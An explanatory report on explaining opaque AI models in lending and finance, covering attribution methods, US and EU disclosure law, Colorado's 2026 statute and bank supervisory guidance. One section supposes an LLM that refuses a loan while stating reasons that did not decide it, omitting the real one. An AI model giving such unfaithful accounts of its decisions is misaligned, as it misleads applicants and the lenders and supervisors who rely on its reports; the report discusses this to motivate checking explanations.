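# Transparency for users of opaque AI models in high-stakes finance: sources, stated reasons and counterfactuals

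## What can and cannot be seen when a large model informs a financial decision?

Banks, insurers and investment firms have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent, what a policy should cost and which securities to buy. A model is transparent to the extent that people can find out why it produced a particular result, which takes little work with the older, simpler models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, financial firms have also adopted large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. LLMs are opaque because their users cannot inspect how an input leads to an output. Either the company that runs the model keeps it closed, or the internals are too complex to read. Users therefore have to find out indirectly why an LLM gave a certain answer.

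### A decision anyone can read

An invented applicant for a personal loan spends 46% of her income on debt payments, has made two late payments in the past year and has a three-year credit history. The lender uses a points scorecard, a traditional tool of consumer credit. The scorecard assigns points to each feature (one input fact used in a decision), and the lender adds them up and approves anyone who reaches 100. For comparison, a reference applicant with debt payments at 25% of income, no late payments and a ten-year credit history gets full marks.

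| Feature | Applicant | Reference applicant | Points scored | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 46% | 25% | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | 0 | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | 10 years | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | | | 65 | 155 | 90 |

With 65 points she falls 35 short, and the lender refuses the loan. The last column ranks debt payments as the main reason, with late payments close behind and her short history a distant third. The table also shows how different circumstances would have changed her score. Ten years of history would have brought her to 80 points, still a refusal, while full marks on debt payments would have brought her to 105 and a loan. She doesn't have to trust the lender's account of any of this, because the table that explains the decision is also the calculation that produced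 it.

This works because each feature has its own line and the score is the sum of those lines. The debt takes off 40 points whatever else is in the application. This simplification can make the score less accurate, because heavy debt may be less worrying in someone with a long clean record, and a scorecard this simple can't account for that.

### Why a language model has no such table

The same application can go to an LLM as ordinary text. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, did this with real loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. They listed 21 features of each loan in a prompt, one per line, and asked three models for the probability that the borrower would repay in full, with a brief explanation. Each model had roughly seven to nine billion weights, which is small for an LLM.

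The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "46%" may become two or three tokens. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from different lists. After a few layers, the numbers that started out as "46" also carry information about the late payments, the wording of the instructions and the rest of the prompt. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

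The weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that control this mixing. The model has billions of them and uses the same ones for a loan application, a recipe and a sonnet. No weight is specific to debt, so a reader could not look up debt payments in a printout of the weights. The 46% affects the answer only in combination with everything around it, so rewording the line above could change how much it counts.

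An LLM is opaque for reasons beyond its size. AlMarri and colleagues compared their LLMs with LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees and adds up their results. They allowed it up to 10,000 trees with up to 63 end points each, which is also too much for a person to read through. They still treat LightGBM as their transparent baseline. This seems fair as a relative judgement, because every branch tests a named column of the data and software can find each place the debt-to-income column is used, whereas an LLM working from a prompt has no columns to trace.

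### What the provider hands over

How much a bank can learn about an LLM also depends on its access to the model. Many models are available only as a closed service that returns text. Suppose a bank submits an application and the model returns "refuse". The bank can lower the debt figure and resubmit as many times as it is willing to pay for, but if the answer stays the same, the bank cannot tell how close the model was to a different one.

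Some services return probabilities along with the text. The bank might then see that "refuse" had a probability of 95% with debt payments at 46% of income and 60% with debt payments at 30%. The answer is the same in both cases, and yet the effect of the debt figure is now measurable. (A probability that the model writes out as part of its answer, as in the LendingClub experiment, is a different thing. It is more generated text, available from any service, and it need not match the probabilities the model computes for its tokens.)

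With downloadable weights, the bank can run the model on its own machines, as AlMarri and colleagues did on four graphics cards. It can record every intermediate number, keep the exact version that handled an application, and rerun it if a complaint arrives two years later. With a closed service, the provider may have retired that version by then. But even with complete access, the bank sees only billions of weights and the numbers they produce, which are still too complex to understand easily.

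A model's transparency also depends on whether the firm built it in-house, whether its source is open or closed, and whether it comes inside a third party's product, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper. Most financial firms appear to use relatively closed models. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms reported workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, supplied 15%.

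### Where financial firms use large models

An LLM can decide a case, advise the person who decides it, or draft a document for that person to read, and each role calls for a different kind of explanation. If the model drafts a memo on a borrower, the reader most urgently needs to know whether the memo matches the file. If the model makes the decision, the reasons for the decision are whatever factors determined the model's output. If the model gives advice, the reasons are harder to identify because they lie partly in the model and partly in the thinking of a loan officer, who may not have followed the advice.

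The most detailed recent evidence on this comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year.

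So in Britain, at least, agents mostly advise. They are also no longer marginal. Generative AI, the category that includes LLMs, made up 56% of all the AI systems that firms reported. In the previous edition of the survey, foundation models made up 17% of use cases, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). The categories and respondents in the two surveys don't match exactly, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

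Other surveys seem to contradict the 2%. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. Much of the disagreement is probably about what "autonomy" means. Nearly half of the British firms had an agent that acts within predefined rules, which is autonomy of a sort. A poll of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, which SAS and Microsoft sponsored, has a similar problem. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 10% of them said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and that 76% expected this within five years. "AI" there can include conventional scoring models, which are not new. In the speech *AI and Central Banking*, Barr (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve,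 recalls a colleague discussing AI in consumer loan underwriting in 1997. The share of banks in which an LLM makes such decisions is presumably lower.

In November 2025, Barr described the use of AI to support lending decisions as experimental, and said its established uses were mostly text analysis, classification, internal search and customer service. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that banks were letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of firms used AI of some kind for credit risk and underwriting and 57% used it for fraud detection, though most of the credit projects were still pilots.

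Insurers seem more hesitant, though the evidence is thinner. Only 66 firms in the Cambridge survey used AI for insurance underwriting and 82 for claims, against 183 for credit risk, but many of those surveyed presumably sell no insurance. Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) summarises a more relevant survey by the software vendor Sapiens, in which 87% of respondents called agentic AI a priority and 16% had adopted it. At investment firms, the models help with research while people decide the trades. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Financial Times.

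Financial firms are delegating more to AI. The FCA's *Mills Review* describes them as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In a survey of British firms, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网 reports from the same survey that 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances.

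### Who wants an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no agreed definition of explainability. The definitions they collected differ partly because their authors had different readers in mind. US regulators focus on how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD focuses on whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about.

The applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down so that she can correct a mistake in her file, contest the decision or do better next time. In many places the law entitles her to some explanation. A few true reasons in plain words will help her do these things, whereas a diagram of the model would not.

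A loan officer or investment analyst deciding whether to follow a model's recommendation needs to know quickly what that particular recommendation is based on. If the model summarised a company's accounts, knowing which page a figure appears on may be more useful to the analyst than any theory of how the model works.

The bank's internal validators care less about any single applicant than about whether the model behaves sensibly over thousands of cases, including kinds of case it hasn't yet processed. They test models independently of the people who built them, as part of model risk management, a bank's procedures for testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. They need evidence they can reproduce, which an LLM doesn't automatically provide because it may give different answers to the same prompt. Barr's requirements for models in core financial business include decisions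 that are "explainable, and replicable", and he added that AI developers still struggle to some extent with both.

The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, wants to hold it to account by checking that it complies with the rules, doesn't discriminate unlawfully and isn't unknowingly underpricing its risks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor's complaint that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. An explanation that satisfies the applicant may be nearly useless for this purpose, because it covers only one of the decisions the supervisor is responsible for.

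### Four forms of transparency, and two ways to judge them

Without a table to read, these people have four substitutes. Feature attribution, the closest to the "points lost" column, estimates how much each feature pushed an output up or down. Source attribution links a statement in the model's output to the document or passage said to support it, such as the bank statement behind a claim about late payments. Stated reasoning is the explanation the model writes before or after its answer. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, the answer would have been yes if debt payments had been 30% of income.

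Unlike a scorecard, an LLM can give reasons for a decision that don't match what determined it. Suppose an LLM refuses an applicant and writes that debt payments at 46% of income and two late payments indicate a high risk of default. Both facts are correct, and a loan officer would accept them as grounds for refusal. The bank then reruns the application with debt payments at 25% and no late payments, and the model still refuses. When the bank restores the original figures and changes only the length of the credit history, from three years to ten, the model approves. The short credit history was preventing approval, but the explanation never mentioned it.

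That explanation is plausible but not faithful. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what produced the output. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If the model had refused because of the order in which the application listed its facts, a faithful explanation would give that order as the reason, and the loan officer would take it for a malfunction.

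A reader can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires an experiment on the model, like the bank's two reruns. The applicant and the loan officer will rarely be able to run one. AlMarri and colleagues therefore treated their models' explanations as unverified claims and checked them against measurements of what affected the predictions.

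## What explanation does the law owe a person refused credit?

An American lender that rejects the applicant whose debt payments are 46% of her income has 30 days to tell her, and must either give her its main reasons or tell her how to get them. In the European Union, she can ask for an explanation of how an automated decision about her was made. Most of these duties are older than LLMs, and none has an exception for a model the lender cannot inspect.

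### Reasons under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Congress intended this requirement to deter discrimination as well as to inform applicants. Regulation B contains the detailed rules for applying the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for the regulation from the Federal Reserve in 2011.

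The duty applies to every "adverse action", which includes closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, the lender must send a written adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them and will get them within 30 days of asking. Very small lenders may give the notice and reasons orally, and a business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks.

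Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must name the principal factors behind the refusal. Telling the applicant that she scored 65 points and needed 100 is not enough, because the regulation expressly rules out citing a failing score or the lender's internal policies as the reason. The regulation sets no fixed number of factors, but according to the official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

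The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying whether three years is too short or how many would be enough. The applicant can guess that a longer history would help. She may find it harder to guess whether a newer or older car would help if the reason is "age of automobile", another example from the commentary. The lender must disclose that factor if it was an actual reason, even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear to her.

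The rules are much stricter about accuracy. The stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The rules therefore require faithfulness, though they don't use the word. The LLM that refused the applicant because of her short credit history gave her debt and late payments as the reasons. A lender that copied this explanation into the notice would be listing factors that didn't decide the case and leaving out her short credit history.

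### Picking the reasons from a score

With a points scorecard, the lender still has to decide which lost points count as the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. With invented averages, the comparison for this applicant might look like this:

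| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 20 | 38 | 18 | 45 | 25 |
| Late payments in the past year | 20 | 42 | 22 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 22 | None (3 above) | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 102 | 37 | 115 | 50 |

Late payments are the main reason for the refusal if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, but debt payments are the main reason if it compares her with all applicants. Her credit history counts slightly in her favour in one comparison and slightly against her in the other. Both rankings come from the same scorecard and the same refusal, and both are lawful because Regulation B lets the lender choose the comparison group. The "main reason" therefore depends on that choice, even when the model is fully transparent.

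The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. Both methods start from the points an applicant scored on each factor, which an LLM doesn't produce. A lender could estimate each feature's effect from outside the model, but it would then have to show that its estimates resemble the results of a calculation it can't perform on that model, and the commentary provides no alternative.

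It isn't clear that an LLM counts as a credit scoring system. Under the commentary as revised in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), credit systems that don't meet the regulation's statistical criteria are "judgmental" systems. A general-purpose LLM that reads an application and answers yes or no would probably be judgmental. The reasons for refusal must then relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but there is no such person if the model decides alone. The general accuracy requirement would still apply, but the lender would have no specific guidance on how to meet it.

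The commentary is more useful for lenders that combine scoring with human judgement, as many do. If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the same facts also went into the score. If her score falls in a gray band that requires an officer's assessment, and the officer refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. A bank whose officers receive advice from an LLM would therefore do well to record both what the model recommended and what the officer reviewed, since an officer who simply agrees with a "high risk" rating has reviewed very little.

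### The separate notice about credit reports

The applicant may also be entitled to a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the companies that compile credit reports and the firms that use them. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports*, anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on such a report must notify the consumer. If a credit score was used in the decision, the notice must include the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the consumer.

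These factors explain the credit bureau's score, whereas the reasons required under ECOA explain the lender's decision. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender does not satisfy ECOA by disclosing the score's key factors or the fact that it used a credit report. If the lender refused because of late payments in the report, it must give the late payments as the reason. The distinction matters more when an LLM reads the report together with the rest of the application. The bureau supplies its factors already written, and they look like reasons, but the model may have given most weight to something else.

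FCRA applies to insurers, landlords and employers as well as lenders. An insurer that rejects someone because of a credit report owes this notice but not a statement of reasons under ECOA, which covers only creditors.

The explanation a lender owes an applicant can depend on how it obtained her records. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. FCRA's disclosure duties depend on whether information came from a source other than the applicant or the lender's own files, so she may have fewer rights if she uploaded her rent receipts than if the lender bought the same history from a reporting company. The article also covers a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unlawful discrimination.

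### What the CFPB withdrew

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. If a lender cannot give accurate reasons while using a model, it may not use that model for credit decisions, and its own failure to understand the model is no defence.

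In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB pointed out that methods that explain a model's output after the fact only approximate the model. It said lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A lender that followed this advice could not have copied the top four factors from an explanation tool into a letter without validating the tool's explanations.

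A second circular followed in September 2023, and the CFPB (2024) later published it in the Federal Register. It covered the sample notices attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusing credit. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the list if the real one is different. For example, if an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because of its pay. Similarly, a lender that cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped would probably have to disclose more than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers had used pawn shops and night clubs.

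*Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the CFPB withdrew on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal changed little in law, because the circulars were policy statements that by their own terms imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The passages they relied on are in Regulation B and its commentary, including the requirements that reasons be specific, describe the factors actually used and leave out no principal factor. The rule against ticking the closest box also comes from the commentary. Regulation B has no exception that would let a lender plead complexity.

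The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit position on opaque models, its worked examples and its warning about approximations. Lenders may reasonably infer that the agency is now less interested in pursuing such cases. But state attorneys general and bank regulators can also enforce federal consumer finance law, and applicants can sue under ECOA.

### What the 2026 rule changed

The CFPB amended Regulation B itself on April 22, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, the amendments took effect on July 21. They changed three things:

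- **Disparate impact.** The regulation no longer recognises claims that a neutral policy is unlawful merely because it hits a protected group harder. A neutral factor is still unlawful if a lender uses it as an intentional proxy for, say, race.
- **Discouragement.** The ban on discouraging applicants now covers only statements that the lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic.
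- **Special programmes.** For-profit lenders face new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

The CFPB did not amend § 1002.9 or its commentary, so the duty to give reasons is unchanged. Under the revised text, someone turned away from a special programme must still receive the usual notice.

Still, the reasons may now be less useful to some applicants. Suppose a woman's notice gives "profession" as the principal reason, and the professions the model marks down are mostly held by women. Before July 2026, she could have cited Regulation B to argue that this effect alone was unlawful unless the lender could justify it. Under the new text, she would need evidence that the lender intended to disadvantage women. The notice is unlikely to provide that evidence, because it doesn't have to explain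 why a factor counted.

The courts may yet restore the older rules. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. They didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them. Both suits concern the three changes, so neither threatens the duty to give reasons.

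### Europe: whose decision is it?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

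Credit scoring exposed a gap in this scheme, because the firm that computes the score is often not the one that refuses the loan. In the *SCHUFA* case, a bank refused a woman a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied them with information.

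In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be unable to get information about the score, because the bank would have a duty to provide it but no access to it, while the credit bureau would have no duty to share it. The same reasoning could presumably apply to a company that supplies an LLM's risk assessment to a bank. If the bank nearly always follows the assessment, Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply even if a loan officer signs off on the decision.

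### Europe: what counts as an explanation?

The *SCHUFA* judgment didn't settle how much the applicant should learn. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough.

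CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told her little more than that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". The company disclosed nothing further after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had told her enough, so CK went to court.

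The information CK received showed her to have very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her new case saw clear signs that this was false, since the actual profiling had led to her rejection. This is a real example of an unfaithful explanation, produced without a neural network. An expert appointed by the court concluded that CK should get her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the company should also provide a list of scores it had computed with the same rule over a full year. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

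The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest a decision or comment on it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. The firm must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

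A formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. Publishing an LLM's billions of weights would fail for the same reason. But the Court also held that complexity doesn't excuse a firm from explaining. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. In CK's case, the company also had to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one that led to her rejection.

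The Court suggested that one way to explain a credit profile is to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could write to the loan applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt payments had been 25% of her income, but not if she had had ten years of credit history and everything else had stayed the same. The scorecard supports both of these counterfactual explanations. The Court left it to the Vienna court to judge whether such an explanation would be sufficient, so a lender can't assume that one counterfactual will always be enough.

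The Court also held that a trade secret does not automatically justify withholding an explanation. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant can see. The Court found that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

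### Newer European rights

The GDPR's limit to "solely" automated decisions excludes many credit decisions, because lenders often use AI to advise a person who then decides. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since November 20, 2026, covers more of these cases. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

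The consumer can then ask the lender for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or loans above €100,000, and as with any directive, her rights against a lender come from the national law that implements it. But for an ordinary personal loan, it is now a simpler basis for a request than the GDPR, because she doesn't have to show that the lender relied heavily on automated processing.

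Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly and adversely affects them. They can ask the firm using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those for assessing people's creditworthiness and for pricing life and health insurance, but not those for detecting financial fraud.

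It is unclear when this right begins. Article 86 and most of the duties on such high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since moved those duties to December 2027 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on remedies, which the European Commission's original proposal for the delay did not list. A claimant could therefore argue that the right already exists. A lender could answer that it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the delayed provisions. The dispute hardly matters for most consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It matters more to someone whose insurer charged them a higher premium based on an AI system's output.

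### Colorado

Colorado is about to add a state-level duty. On May 14, 2026, its governor signed a law replacing the state's more ambitious AI Act of 2024. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, so, like the Consumer Credit Directive, it can cover a model that only advises. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* defines an adverse outcome as a decision that denies, ends or materially restricts a consumer's access to something. After such an outcome, the firm has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the technology's role.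 The consumer can also ask for the personal data the technology used, correct factual errors and request "meaningful human review", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must describe the decision and offer a simple way to request more information about the technology.

For banks, the right to the data may be the biggest change. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that they will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account. Federal law already entitles the applicant to the principal reasons, but she can't tell from a factor such as "late payments" that the lender counted two when there was only one. She could see that mistake in the data. A description of the technology's role, however, could be accurate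 without giving her any reasons. A lender might truthfully write that a model assessed her application and that an officer relied on the assessment, and she would have to get the reasons from the federal notice.

Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules. They set out when a firm may decline a request for human review and, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), expressly include loan servicing and debt collection among the financial services the law covers. Lenders will therefore have to look at automated decisions about existing customers as well as new applicants. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing action, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

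| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | Refusal of credit or worse terms, with any technology | Specific principal reasons | Credit applicant, within 30 days, or on request if the notice offers this | In force |
| FCRA (US) | Adverse action based even partly on a consumer report | Notice, any credit score used and its key factors | Consumer, automatically | In force |
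| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Person affected, on request | In force since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Explanation of the assessment, its logic, risks and effect on the decision | Consumer, on request | November 20, 2026 |
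| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Person affected, on request | August 2026 or December 2027, depending on the reading |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Adverse outcome that automated technology materially influenced | Role of the technology, with access to data and human review on request | Consumer, within 30 days | January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it |

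### Do technical explanations satisfy these laws?

Lenders often explain complex models with feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. These estimates may not meet the legal standard. American law requires an explanation to give the factors "actually considered or scored", and European law requires the principles "actually applied". An approximation may get these wrong without the lender noticing. The CFPB made essentially this point in a footnote to its 2022 circular, which has since been withdrawn, though the withdrawal doesn't affect how accurate the approximations are.

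In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection. They worked out what explanations would need to achieve under several areas of European law, including the GDPR and product liability. They found that each area calls for different properties and that existing methods don't fully deliver them. The main weaknesses were limited faithfulness, which they call correctness, and a lack of reliable estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. So a lender can't assume that a tool that suits one legal purpose will suit another.

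The law has never demanded a complete account of a credit refusal. Regulation B accepts two methods that can rank an applicant's reasons differently, and the Court of Justice rejected the full formula as an explanation. Both positions leave room for simplification. An estimate that correctly identifies debt and late payments as the main factors could be adequate even if it weights them 55 to 45 when the correct weights are 60 to 40.

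This reply works only if the simplified explanation is true. A lender would have to test its own model to find out how often the available methods name the wrong factor. The Court's suggestion of varying the data produces explanations that are easier to check. If a lender tells an applicant, "You would have been approved with debt payments at 25% of income," it can check this by changing the figure and running the model again. There is no such simple test for a claim that debt accounted for 40% of the decision.

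The applicant can't run either check herself. The Vienna court worried that the right to an explanation would be worthless if firms could give false ones, and the expert's list of other people's scores was meant to guard against this. The Court of Justice gave CK a right to her own data and to an explanation of the discrepancy she had found, and it sent disputes about secret information to an authority or a judge. But an applicant who receives a false but believable explanation will usually have no reason to complain. CK noticed the problem only because the company's account of her excellent credit plainly contradicted its refusal to trust her with €10 a month.

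## What do bank supervisors expect firms to be able to explain?

Bank supervisors are better placed than applicants to catch a false explanation. Their examiners can ask for a model's test results, question the people who approved it and compare how it treated thousands of applicants. But they mainly check whether the bank understands and controls its model. A bank that tests its model carefully and keeps its losses low might still send applicants letters that give the wrong reasons. It might also give every applicant accurate reasons while the model underestimates the risk of a whole class of loans.

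Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explanations from local ones. Global explanations describe a model's general behaviour and matter most to supervisors and validators. Local explanations identify the inputs behind one output, such as a refusal.

### The American guidance before and after April 2026

For 15 years, American supervision of banks' models was based on guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies expected the departments that used a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results didn't seem to make sense. A bank that bought a model and couldn't see inside it could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models.

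The OCC addressed AI more directly in a 2021 booklet for its examiners. The booklet defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand how an AI system reaches its decisions and what those decisions are. If a model's design was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use.

On April 17, 2026, the agencies withdrew both documents, along with a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced their replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers a model's development, validation, monitoring and governance. Validation includes checking conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense for its purpose) and analysing outcomes, for instance by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones.

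The new guidance is limited in what it can do about opaque models because it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", and sets no enforceable standard for any model. A bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies also expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Because of this exclusion, the guidance applies if a large bank scores the applicant with LightGBM, the decision-tree program that AlMarri and colleagues used as their transparent baseline, but not if it uses an LLM, even though an LLM is much harder to understand. The bank must still operate safely and obey lending law, including the duty to give accurate reasons for a refusal, but it has less official advice on how to do so with an LLM.

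In a news release, the OCC (2026) described the change as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. There is a reasonable case against applying the 2011 approach unchanged to LLMs, since it was written for conventional statistical models. But *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objected that bankers now have to work out for themselves many concerns about AI, especially agents. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

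The OCC's spring risk report listed "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

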